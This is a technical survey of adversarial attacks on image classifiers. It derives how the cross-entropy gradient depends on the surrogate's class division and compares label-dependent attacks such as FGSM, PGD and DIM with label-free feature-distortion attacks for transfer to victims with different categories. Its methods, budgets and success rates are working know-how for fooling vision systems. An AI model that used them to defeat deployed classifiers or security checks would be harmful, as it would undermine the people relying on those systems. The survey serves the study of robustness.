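# Label-dependent and label-free adversarial attacks: the cross-entropy gradient and transfer between models with different categories

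## What adversarial attacks are and where labels enter them

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, computed change to an image that makes the classifier assign the wrong class. The changed image, called an adversarial example, usually looks the same as the original to a person. Attackers rarely have access to the inner workings of the model they want to fool, the victim model. They can instead compute the change on a model they do have, the surrogate model, because a change that fools one network often fools another, an effect called transfer.

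Most attacks are label-dependent because they derive the change from the surrogate's training loss, which compares the model's output with a class label. A smaller family of label-free attacks disturbs the network's internal activations without using the classes. The difference matters most when the surrogate and the attacked model have different categories. Suppose an attacker has a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and wants to fool a classifier that distinguishes 200 species of bird. ImageNet includes some bird categories, but these do not match the 200 species.

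### From pixels to a class

Write $x$ for the image. The layers of the network turn its pixel values into features, which are simply the numbers that an intermediate layer computes, and $h(x)$ stands for the last set of them. The final layer, the class head, turns these features into one score per class:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of learned weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a learned constant. The scores $z_k$ are the logits. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 of them and the bird classifier has 200; the set of categories a model can output is its label space. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of that label:

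$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad J(x,y) = -\log p_y$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a goldfinch the logits 2 for goldfinch, 1 for robin and 0 for jay. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss for the label "goldfinch" is 0.41. If a change to the pixels swaps the first two logits, the probability of goldfinch falls to 0.24, the loss rises to 1.41 and the classifier outputs "robin". An attack raises the loss by adjusting the pixels while the weights stay fixed, whereas training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights.

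### The standard attacks

The attacker works within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, usually a limit on how much any pixel value may change. With $\epsilon = 10$ on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 120 must stay between 110 and 130. The perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and the attacker wants the $\delta$ that makes $J(x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible.

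Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved a simplified version of this problem. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so $J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y)$, where the gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The best use of the budget is then to move every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

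$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up over many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of the classifier GoogLeNet with a perturbation the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

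The linear approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ was one pixel level in their experiments. Clipping moves any value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest allowed value. This iterated attack is called I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form popularised by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes the same kind of steps but begins at a random point inside the budget. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several small images and found that the final losses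 clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. The conjecture concerns the model that supplies the gradient, and a high loss on that model does not guarantee a high loss on a different one.

In fact the iterated attack often transfers worse than the single step. The usual explanation is overfitting: many greedy steps exploit quirks of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, countered this by accumulating gradients across steps,

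$$u_t = \nabla_x J(x_t,y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{u_t}{\|u_t\|_1},$$

and stepping along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients survives, and the division puts gradients of different sizes on one scale. This is MI-FGSM. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, added a random transformation. At each step, with probability $p$, the attacker resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random before computing the gradient. The combination with momentum, which many later papers call DIM, contains the simpler attacks as special cases: $p = 0$ gives MI-FGSM, setting $\mu = 0$ as well gives I-FGSM, and a single step of I-FGSM is FGSM.

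Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran these attacks and many others under one setting, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16. Their ranking agrees with the older experiments. The figures below are success rates, the percentage of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies.

| Attack | Dong and colleagues: Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Xie and colleagues: Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Wang and colleagues: ResNet-50 to VGG-16 |
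|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.2 | 23.5 | 54.6 |
| I-FGSM | 22.8 | 14.8 | 36.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 48.8 | 36.6 | 57.9 |
| DIM (with momentum) | not tested | 63.9 | 71.0 |

I-FGSM succeeded almost every time on the surrogate in all three studies, so its low transfer is not a sign of a weak optimiser. Momentum and input diversity change how the attacker samples and averages the gradient, but they do not change $J$. Every victim in the table also has the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as its surrogate. The gains therefore show that the attacks depend less on one network's weights and architecture, but not whether they transfer better between models with different categories. *The Scissors Effect*, a paper from June 2026, reports that the benefit of input diversity breaks down when the surrogate is robust to adversarial examples, and that resizing causes most of the harm.

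All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. The alternative is to train a perturbation generator, a second network that, once trained, outputs a perturbed image in a single pass. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained its generator on the roughly 1.2 million ImageNet training images, while its image-by-image baselines needed 100 gradient steps per image. A generator can be trained with a cross-entropy loss or a loss on features, so using one does not determine whether the attack depends on labels.

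### Goals and scores

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer $y^*$, so the attacker lowers $J(x,y^*)$ instead of raising $J(x,y)$, which changes the plus sign in the update to a minus. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. A targeted attack requires the surrogate to have the target class, and an ImageNet model has no class for most of the 200 bird species.

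The literature mostly uses two scores. A stronger attack raises the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under attack, and lowers the accuracy after attack, which is the share of attacked inputs that the victim still classifies correctly. The two scores don't always add up to 100%, because an image that the victim already got wrong counts toward the fooling rate if the attack moves it to a different wrong class, but the accuracy stays the same. Readers also need the clean accuracy to interpret accuracy after attack, since a weak classifier scores low without any attack. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on images that every network in the study classified correctly.

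### Four mismatches between surrogate and victim

The simplest mismatch is in architecture. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 arrange their layers differently, but their ImageNet versions learned from the same photographs and output the same classes. The label spaces can also differ, as when one model has 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other has 200 bird species. The image domain can differ too. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, contains 32-by-32-pixel crops, and Zhang and colleagues measured a spread of pixel values about twice as large in ImageNet as in SVHN. Finally, the victim may perform another task, such as object detection, which locates objects in a scene, or segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) tested their attack on both in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*.

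Experiments tend to mix these mismatches. Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16 as one of the surrogates to attack a bird classifier built on ResNet-50 for the CUB-200-2011 dataset. The two models differ in architecture and categories, and to some degree in their images, since the bird dataset's pictures all show birds and have a higher resolution. Zhang and colleagues call the bird dataset a separate "domain", and the term cross-domain transfer has come to cover such cases. Wang and colleagues instead put transfer across datasets under one heading and use "cross-domain" for another, which includes changes of task. The term therefore doesn't reliably show which mismatches a paper tested.

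The bird classifier had an accuracy of 87.35% on clean images. With a budget of 10, PGD on the VGG-16 surrogate lowered it only to 80.65%, and DIM to 70.02%. The generator of Zhang and colleagues, trained to disturb VGG-16's features, lowered it to 32.74%. The generator differs from PGD both in its loss, which uses no labels, and in its training on more than a million images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the missing labels.

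### Three places where labels enter

Labels enter the FGSM update in three ways. First, the loss $J(x,y)$ includes the label $y$. Second, the gradient passes through the class head. To compute $\nabla_x J$, the attacker works backwards from the loss through the probabilities, the logits and the class weights $w_k$ to the features and then the pixels, so the direction of the perturbation depends on which classes the surrogate has. Third, the weights that produce $h(x)$ were trained on labelled images.

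An attacker with an unlabelled bird photograph can run the same attack using a pseudo-label, the class that the surrogate predicts. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) recommended this for a different reason in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They had trained a model on FGSM examples and found that it classified such examples more accurately than clean images. They attributed this to a simple pattern that a one-step attack with the true label leaves in the image, from which the model can infer the label. They called the effect label leaking, and it disappeared when the attack did not use the true label.

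A pseudo-label attack is still label-dependent. When the surrogate classifies an image correctly, the pseudo-label matches the true label, so FGSM produces the same perturbation with either. For a bird species that ImageNet lacks, the surrogate may predict another bird or something else entirely, and the attack then pushes the image away from that ImageNet class. The direction of the perturbation still depends on the 1,000 categories, even though no person labelled the image. Kurakin and colleagues also suggested a variant that increases the cross-entropy between the full sets of predicted probabilities before and after the change. This variant is label-dependent too, because the clean prediction acts as a soft label and the gradient still passes through the class head.

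A feature loss removes more. Naseer and colleagues increased the distance

$$\mathcal{L}(x',x) = \|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)\|_2,$$

where $h_\ell$ denotes the features at an intermediate layer $\ell$, in their case a convolutional layer of VGG-16. Since the distance is zero when $x' = x$, they added random noise before the first step. The formula has no $y$ in it, and the backward computation starts at layer $\ell$, so the class head plays no part. They call their method "unsupervised" and cross-entropy attacks "supervised". They also count an earlier feature attack by Zhou and colleagues among the supervised ones, on the ground that it kept a cross-entropy term.

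"Unsupervised" describes the loss accurately but is misleading about the model, because this VGG-16 learned its features by separating ImageNet categories. Zhang and colleagues' generator relies on classifiers with the same kind of training. Features that help distinguish 1,000 classes may still reflect some of those distinctions after the attacker discards the class head. Only a self-supervised encoder, which learns from images without class labels, prevents labels from entering the attack by this third route.

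| Attack | Label in the loss | Gradient through the class head | Surrogate trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the true label | yes, from a person | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy with a pseudo-label | yes, from the surrogate | yes | yes |
| Feature loss on an ImageNet classifier | no | no | yes |
| Feature loss on a self-supervised encoder | no | no | no |

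## How the cross-entropy gradient depends on the class division

The class division affects the cross-entropy gradient at the step from the logits back to the last features, where the gradient becomes a weighted sum of differences between the classes' weight vectors. The gradient therefore has no component along feature directions that don't help to distinguish the surrogate's classes.

### From the loss to the pixels

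Putting the softmax formula into $J = -\log p_y$ gives

$$J = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first term has derivative $-1$ with respect to the true class's logit and 0 with respect to the others. The second has derivative $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_k$, which is just $p_k$. Together they give

$$\nabla_z J = p - e_y,$$

where $p$ lists the probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. For the goldfinch photograph, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the logit gradient is roughly $(-0.33, 0.24, 0.09)$. An attack therefore lowers the goldfinch logit and raises the other two, robin more than jay. The entries always add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one.

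Since $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the logit of class $k$ changes with the features at the rate $w_k$. The chain rule multiplies each entry of the logit gradient by the weights of its class and adds up the results:

$$\nabla_h J = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y = \sum_k p_k (w_k - w_y)$$

Each term of the gradient points from the true class towards another class and is weighted by that other class's probability. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) derives the same expression for targeted attacks, with the target class in place of $y$.

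To get from the features to the pixels, let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial h / \partial x$, with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value. Then

$$\nabla_x J = A^{\top} \nabla_h J = \sum_k p_k (\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y),$$

and FGSM moves every pixel value according to the sign of this vector. The matrix $A$ depends on the image and on the trained network, but the label chosen for the attack doesn't appear in it. The label and the class head influence the perturbation only through $\nabla_h J$.

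The probabilities give more weight in the sum to classes that the surrogate already scores highly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, worked through a three-class case with logits 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the logit gradient is $(-0.36, 0.29, 0.07)$. They concluded that cross-entropy tends to move an image towards a semantically close class. For the goldfinch this class is the robin, and moving the image towards it fools a victim model only if that model puts goldfinches and robins in different categories.

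### Feature directions that get no signal

With $K$ classes there are $K-1$ differences $w_k - w_y$ with $k \neq y$, so the feature gradient lies in a space of at most $K-1$ dimensions. This space is the same for every image and every label, because the difference between any two class weights is a combination of the differences from $w_y$. The gradient has no component along a feature direction $v$ if $v \cdot (w_k - w_y) = 0$ for every $k$. Moving the features along such a direction changes all logits by the same amount, often zero, and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

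How much this excludes depends on the network. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its class head. If it classifies CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the gradient is limited to at most 9 of the 512 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, and the 1,000 ImageNet classes allow at most 999 dimensions, so at least 1,049 get no signal. An ImageNet version of ResNet-18 has fewer features than classes, so the limit excludes no dimensions. Even then, the gradient for one image is weighted mostly toward the few classes with a substantial probability.

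Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising images from outside the training classes, have found the same limitation. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) points out that two images get the same score when their features differ only in the null space of the class weights, the set of directions that change no logit. Its dimension is the number of features minus the rank of the weight matrix. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether these directions contain anything useful. One detection score they tested uses only the angle between an image's features and the space that the class weights span. With an ImageNet classifier, this angle separated photographs of textures from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 95.5%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. So the directions that don't affect the logits carry information about images, but this result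 doesn't show whether they carry the distinctions that a particular victim needs.

### A worked example

Suppose the surrogate's last three features measure yellow plumage, red on the breast and length of the bill. Real features rarely have such tidy meanings, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. The goldfinch photograph has the features $h = (1, 0.5, 1)$, and the class weights are

$$w_1 = (2,0,0), \quad w_2 = (0,2,0), \quad w_3 = (0,0,0)$$

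for goldfinch, robin and jay, with all constants $b_k$ equal to zero. The logits are again 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to three places. The feature gradient is

$$\nabla_h J = 0.245\,(-2,2,0) + 0.090\,(-2,0,0) \approx (-0.670,\ 0.489,\ 0).$$

The attack removes yellow and adds red. The gradient's third component is exactly zero because bill length does not separate any of the three classes. If a victim model computes the same features but classifies birds as long-billed or short-billed, an attacker who could edit the features directly could follow this gradient for any number of steps without changing the victim's prediction.

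The division of the classes also affects the directions that do get a signal. Merge goldfinch and robin into one label, "small bird", and keep the image, the features and the weights as they are. The new label's probability is $0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910$. For a merged set of classes $S$, the gradient of the loss becomes

$$\nabla_h J_S = \sum_{k \notin S} p_k (w_k - \bar{w}_S), \qquad \bar{w}_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} p_j w_j}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}.$$

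The average weight $\bar{w}_S$ is about $(1.46, 0.54, 0)$, and the jay is the only class left outside the set. The result is

$$0.090 \times (-1.46,\ -0.54,\ 0) \approx (-0.132,\ -0.048,\ 0).$$

The second component has changed sign. With three labels, the attack adds red because robin is the nearest wrong answer. With two labels, robin counts as correct, so the attack removes red along with yellow. The gradient also shrinks to about a sixth of its length, because the one remaining wrong answer has a probability of only 0.09.

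A surrogate trained on the merged labels from the start would also learn different features and weights, both of which the example holds fixed. The closest experiment is in *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019), which fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50 on different selections of 50 bird species from CUB-200. It then attacked the models with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The perturbations had to be more than twice as large for the selection of easily distinguished species as for the selection of similar ones. This agrees with the smaller gradient in the merged case, although the selections differed in their photographs as well as their categories.

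### Saturation

The weights on the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, so the gradient almost vanishes when the surrogate is confident in the true class. With two classes, a logit gap of 6 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.0025, and a gap of 20 gives it about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient does not weaken these attacks as long as the computer can still represent it.

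Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD against a defended CIFAR-10 classifier and found that nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero. The attack failed, so the classifier looked robust. They then divided all logits by a constant, and PGD became much more effective. The division preserves the order of the logits, and therefore every prediction, but gives the wrong classes more probability. It also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes, which changes the mixture of class differences in the gradient.

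Once an untargeted attack has fooled the surrogate, saturation is no longer a problem. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, approximated the gradient for different levels of confidence. When the model confidently predicts a class $r$ other than the class $y$ used in the loss, the pixel gradient is close to $\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$. They were considering targeted attacks, where $y$ is the target, but the formula holds for any label.

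In the bird example, one gradient step with step size 1 moves the features from $(1, 0.5, 1)$ to about $(0.33, 0.99, 1)$. The surrogate now gives "robin" a probability of 0.71, and the gradient at the new point is $(-1.62, 1.42, 0)$, more than twice as long as before. As the probability of robin approaches one, the gradient approaches $w_2 - w_1 = (-2, 2, 0)$. Further steps widen the gap between robin and goldfinch, but the gradient's bill component stays at zero. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which proposed a modified loss called relativistic cross-entropy, argues that ordinary cross-entropy gives weaker updates once the model misclassifies the image. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula for the logit gradient, $p - e_y$, whose true-class entry is largest in magnitude when $p_y$ is near zero.

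In a targeted attack, by contrast, the gradient is strong at first and fades as the attack succeeds. Weng and colleagues tracked 50 targeted adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and saw the gap between the target's logit and the others rise quickly in the first few steps, then level off. Additional steps hardly improved the attack's transfer to VGG-16.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured how features move under untargeted attacks. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 well past perfect training accuracy. With such training, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class weights align with the class means after the overall mean is subtracted. The difference $w_k - w_y$ then points from the cluster of class $y$ to that of class $k$. Ten steps of PGD with a budget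 of 8 moved the features from the true class's cluster to near the cluster of a wrong class. The angles between the means of the attacked features and the original means of the predicted classes were small compared with the angle of about 96 degrees between the means of two classes. Random noise of the same size barely disturbed the clusters.

This is close to what the formula predicts, since any wrong class that gains probability also gains weight in the next gradient. But the attacked features varied in length and were more scattered than the clean ones, so the attack did more than move them from one mean to another. The measurements also come from training images, and the features cluster less tightly on new images, which attackers usually use.

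The numbers used as training labels also affect the gradient, even when the classes stay the same. Label smoothing replaces the usual 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest with less extreme values. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 produced logits between roughly −5 and 15, while strong smoothing confined them to about −0.08 to 0.7. If the correct class has a logit of 0.7 and the nine others have −0.08, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 and each of the others 0.09. The gradient then pushes towards all nine wrong classes almost equally.

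Under PGD, the smoothed model kept about 75% accuracy, while the ordinary model's accuracy fell to zero. But an attack with a different loss and 20 varied starting points cut the smoothed model's accuracy to 0.15%, and adversarial examples computed on an ordinary model also fooled the smoothed one. Fu and colleagues attributed PGD's failure mainly to misleading local directions. Changing the training labels had made the model's gradient less useful to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool.

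### How the perturbation reaches other features

The argument so far concerns features, but an attacker changes pixels. To a first approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the features by $A\delta$. If the attacker takes a step of size $s$ along the pixel gradient, the features change by

$$A\delta = s\,A A^{\top} \nabla_h J.$$

Each entry of $AA^{\top}$ measures how much two features respond to the same pixels in the same way. If the entry for plumage and bill length isn't zero, an attack on the plumage feature also changes the bill-length feature.

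Suppose this entry is 0.3, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0. A step with $s = 1$ then changes the features by about $(-0.670, 0.489, -0.201)$. The bill length falls even though the third component of the feature gradient is zero. Assume the victim classifies a bill as short when the bill-length feature is below 0.5. If the gradient keeps its initial value, the surrogate's prediction flips at $s \approx 0.43$ and the victim's at $s \approx 2.5$, nearly six times as far. A cross-entropy attack can therefore fool a victim with unrelated categories, but it uses its perturbation budget inefficiently.

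The sign operation adds to the side effects. It moves pixel values equally far whether their gradients are tiny or large, so the actual step is no longer $A^{\top}\nabla_h J$. A victim with a different architecture has its own matrix, $A_v$, so the perturbation $\delta$ changes its features by about $A_v\delta$. The size of this change depends on whether the two networks respond to the same pixel patterns.

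There is some evidence that useful patterns overlap, with the fragile patterns that attacks exploit belonging to larger patterns that people recognise, as whiskers belong to a cat. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained a classifier on images with random labels, perturbing each image so that an existing network predicted its label. Only fragile patterns should predict such labels. They then tested it on images rebuilt so that only robust patterns, those that survive small perturbations, were informative. On CIFAR-10 it scored 21% to 23%, compared with 10% for guessing.

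In a stricter control, the robust patterns indicated the wrong class during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 11–14%, barely above chance. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it was 22–24%, about twice chance. The fragile and robust patterns therefore seem to overlap, more clearly in the ImageNet images. If a perturbation aimed at one class difference damages part of a beak, a victim model that uses beaks to distinguish other classes may also misclassify the image.

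The spillover is limited, because the attack left much of the class information in the early layers intact. In the networks of Su and colleagues, a simple classifier that assigned early-layer features to the nearest class mean still got about 40% of the adversarial examples right, while the full network got none right.

An attacker can also vary the class division during the attack. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tests surrogates and victims whose sets of classes only partly overlap. At each step, its modified PGD computes perturbations with 100 different random selections of the surrogate's class outputs hidden, then averages them, to stop the attack from relying on an "easy" neighbouring class, such as a second breed of dog. The number of shared classes made almost no difference to this attack's success. With ordinary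 PGD the relationship was irregular, and success tended to rise with the number of shared classes on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but to fall on CIFAR-100. The geometry of the class head therefore can't predict transfer by itself. The masked attack's steadier results are consistent with individual class outputs causing part of the variation, though averaging 100 perturbations could steady an attack for other reasons.

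### Images that belong to no source class

The formula needs a label $y$ from the surrogate's classes, but a photograph from the victim's domain may not have one. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) gave two examples in *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models*: ImageNet has no class for "batteries", and "alarm clock" could correspond to its analog clock, digital clock or wall clock. The usual solution is to use the surrogate's top-scoring class as a pseudo-label, but for such an image that class may be close to arbitrary.

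Suppose the three-bird surrogate receives a photograph of a curlew, a wader with a very long bill, and computes the features $(0.5, 0.4, 2)$. The logits are 1, 0.8 and 0, so the pseudo-label is "goldfinch" and the feature gradient is about $(-1.09, 0.75, 0)$. A second photograph of the same bird has slightly less yellow and slightly more red, with features $(0.4, 0.5, 2)$. The pseudo-label is now "robin" and the gradient is about $(0.75, -1.09, 0)$, nearly the opposite direction. The long bill, the bird's most distinctive trait, affects neither gradient.

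Close contests like this should be more common for unfamiliar images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that images from outside the training classes tend to have a lower top logit and higher remaining logits than familiar ones. Their probabilities are therefore flatter, which helps the attacker because saturation is less likely and the first gradient is strong. But Wang, Li and colleagues describe an exception, a model that can confidently assign a photograph of a crab to the class "clapping". An attack with that pseudo-label starts from a weak gradient and aims to make the crab look less like clapping to the model.

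Zhang, Song and colleagues replaced the single pseudo-label with a soft label, the average of the surrogate's predicted probabilities over labelled images of one victim category, such as alarm clocks. The soft label can divide its weight among several kinds of clock, so it depends less on any one photograph. But it requires labelled examples from the victim's domain, and it doesn't enlarge the space of available directions. If $s$ is the soft label, the cross-entropy gradient at the logits is $p - s$, whose entries still add up to zero, so the feature gradient is still a combination of class differences. The same is true of any loss computed only from the surrogate's probabilities, because adding a constant to all logits doesn't change them. Zhang, Song and colleagues used their gradient only to guide a search that also queried the victim, and they noted that it doesn't align perfectly with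 the victim's true gradient.

A poor pseudo-label matters less when the victim has the same classes as the surrogate. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* trained a perturbation generator on paintings, with an ImageNet ResNet-152 as the surrogate and its predictions in place of true labels. Many paintings have no correct ImageNet class, but with ordinary cross-entropy the generator still reached fooling rates of 66% to 79% on ImageNet photographs against four other ImageNet classifiers. The gradient consisted of differences between ImageNet classes whatever class the surrogate assigned to a painting, and all four victims had to distinguish between those same classes. A classifier for 200 bird species may depend on very few of these distinctions.

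## Why perturbations tied to classes transfer less well

Researchers have offered three explanations for the weak transfer of label-dependent attacks:

- **Missing directions.** The cross-entropy gradient has no component along features that the surrogate's classes don't need, and the victim may rely on exactly those features.
- **Overfitting.** Over many steps, an attack adapts to the surrogate's own decision boundary, the set of points where its prediction changes. Other networks have their boundaries elsewhere.
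- **Specialised layers.** The late layers of a trained classifier may keep little beyond what its training labels required.

All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Missing directions should matter mainly when the victim and surrogate are trained to separate different categories. Overfitting should reduce transfer even between two ImageNet models, and more attack steps should reduce it further. Specialised layers should weaken any attack that uses them, even one whose loss contains no label.

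### Overfitting and the feature-distortion experiment

The evidence for overfitting comes from models that share the same classes. Between these models, I-FGSM transfers worse than a single-step attack, and adding momentum more than recovers the loss in transfer. Other changes to the optimiser help far more. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack seven other ImageNet networks and five defences. Averaged over these targets, I-FGSM succeeded 21.7% of the time, while MEF, an attack that searches for perturbations around which the classification loss stays high in every direction, succeeded 75.7% of the time. Both attacks use a classification loss on the same surrogate, so the difference does not come from removing labels.

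In 2018 Naseer and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's internal features. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs using Inception-v3, with varying numbers of steps, and tested them on Inception-v4. They also measured feature distortion, which is the distance between the features of the clean and perturbed images and the quantity their label-free attack maximises. As I-FGSM took more steps, the distortion shrank and Inception-v4 classified more of the images correctly. With MI-FGSM, both distortion and transfer held steady. The accuracies below are for a perturbation budget of 16, with ten steps for the iterated attacks.

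| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Accuracy of Inception-v3 (%) | Accuracy of Inception-v4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| FGSM | 22.0 | 62.5 |
| I-FGSM | 0.0 | 82.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.0 | 47.1 |

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in fooling rates. It concludes that feature distortion "has a direct impact on transferability", so an attacker should maximise it directly, without labels.

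The experiment does not establish a causal link between distortion and transfer. The two changed together, but the experiment never varied distortion on its own, and momentum may affect each of them separately. Label use cannot explain the difference in transfer between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, because both attacks use the same loss with the same labels.

The size of the perturbation could also explain both trends. In the 2018 description of I-FGSM, the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, which gives 1.6 for a budget of 16 and ten steps. A pixel value then reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the gradient is positive seven times and negative three times, the pixel value ends up 6.4 from its original value. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16. Momentum averages the gradients, which should make their signs more consistent and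 let more pixel values reach the limit. A perturbation that uses less of its budget will usually distort features less and transfer less, whatever the loss. Comparing perturbations of equal overall size would show how much of the effect is not due to size.

A more direct test would be to maximise distortion on Inception-v3 and check whether transfer to Inception-v4 improves. But Naseer and colleagues found that Inception and ResNet models "do not offer enough distortion" within the budget for such an attack, and they used VGG-16 instead. The correlation and the successful feature attack therefore come from different surrogates.

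Attacks overfit partly to chance features of the surrogate's training. The 2021 paper *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* used 100 victim models to compare two surrogates trained from different random initial weights, and found that transfer differed noticeably between the two.

### Which layer to disturb

If late layers specialise in the surrogate's labels, an attack on earlier features should transfer better. Naseer and colleagues tested this in 2020 by maximising feature distortion at different layers of VGG-16. Distorting conv3.3, the seventh of the network's thirteen convolutional layers, gave the best transfer. They suggested that the first layers learn only low-level features, while the deeper ones become "too specific to the label space".

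This explanation fits their own test poorly. The victim was an Inception-v3 model trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as VGG-16, so features specialised for those classes should still matter to it. VGG-16's deeper layers may instead have been specific to that network, or harder to disturb within the perturbation budget.

An appendix to *Beyond ImageNet Attack* gives better evidence because it varies the victim as well as the layer. Zhang and colleagues trained perturbation generators against features at several depths of four ImageNet networks. With ResNet-152, a shallow layer worked best against classifiers for small or low-resolution images, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A middle layer worked best against classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft, and a deep layer transferred better to other ImageNet models. None of these generators used a label in its loss, so the results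 give some support to the third explanation. The surrogate's late features seem to suit victims that resemble it.

The result for ImageNet victims conflicts with the 2020 finding that a middle layer beats the deep ones, although one study optimised each image separately and the other trained a generator. The appendix also can't separate the effect of labels from that of images, because the victims differ in both. CIFAR-10 has broad categories such as cats and trucks, which ImageNet covers in more detail, while ImageNet lacks most of the bird species. Yet the attack needed an earlier layer for the low-resolution group than for the birds. Image differences may therefore matter more than category differences when choosing a layer.

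Depth causes a further problem for comparisons between label-dependent and label-free attacks. Cross-entropy depends on the network's final outputs, while the best-known feature losses use a middle layer. The possible combinations are:

| Where the loss applies | With class information | Without class information |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the network | Cross-entropy | Distance between the last features |
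| Middle of the network | Feature loss weighted by importance to a class | Distance between conv3.3 features |

Most comparisons are between cross-entropy and a middle-layer distance, which differ in both depth and label use. Comparing cross-entropy with a distance between the last features would keep the depth almost the same, and comparing a conv3.3 loss with and without class information would keep it exactly the same.

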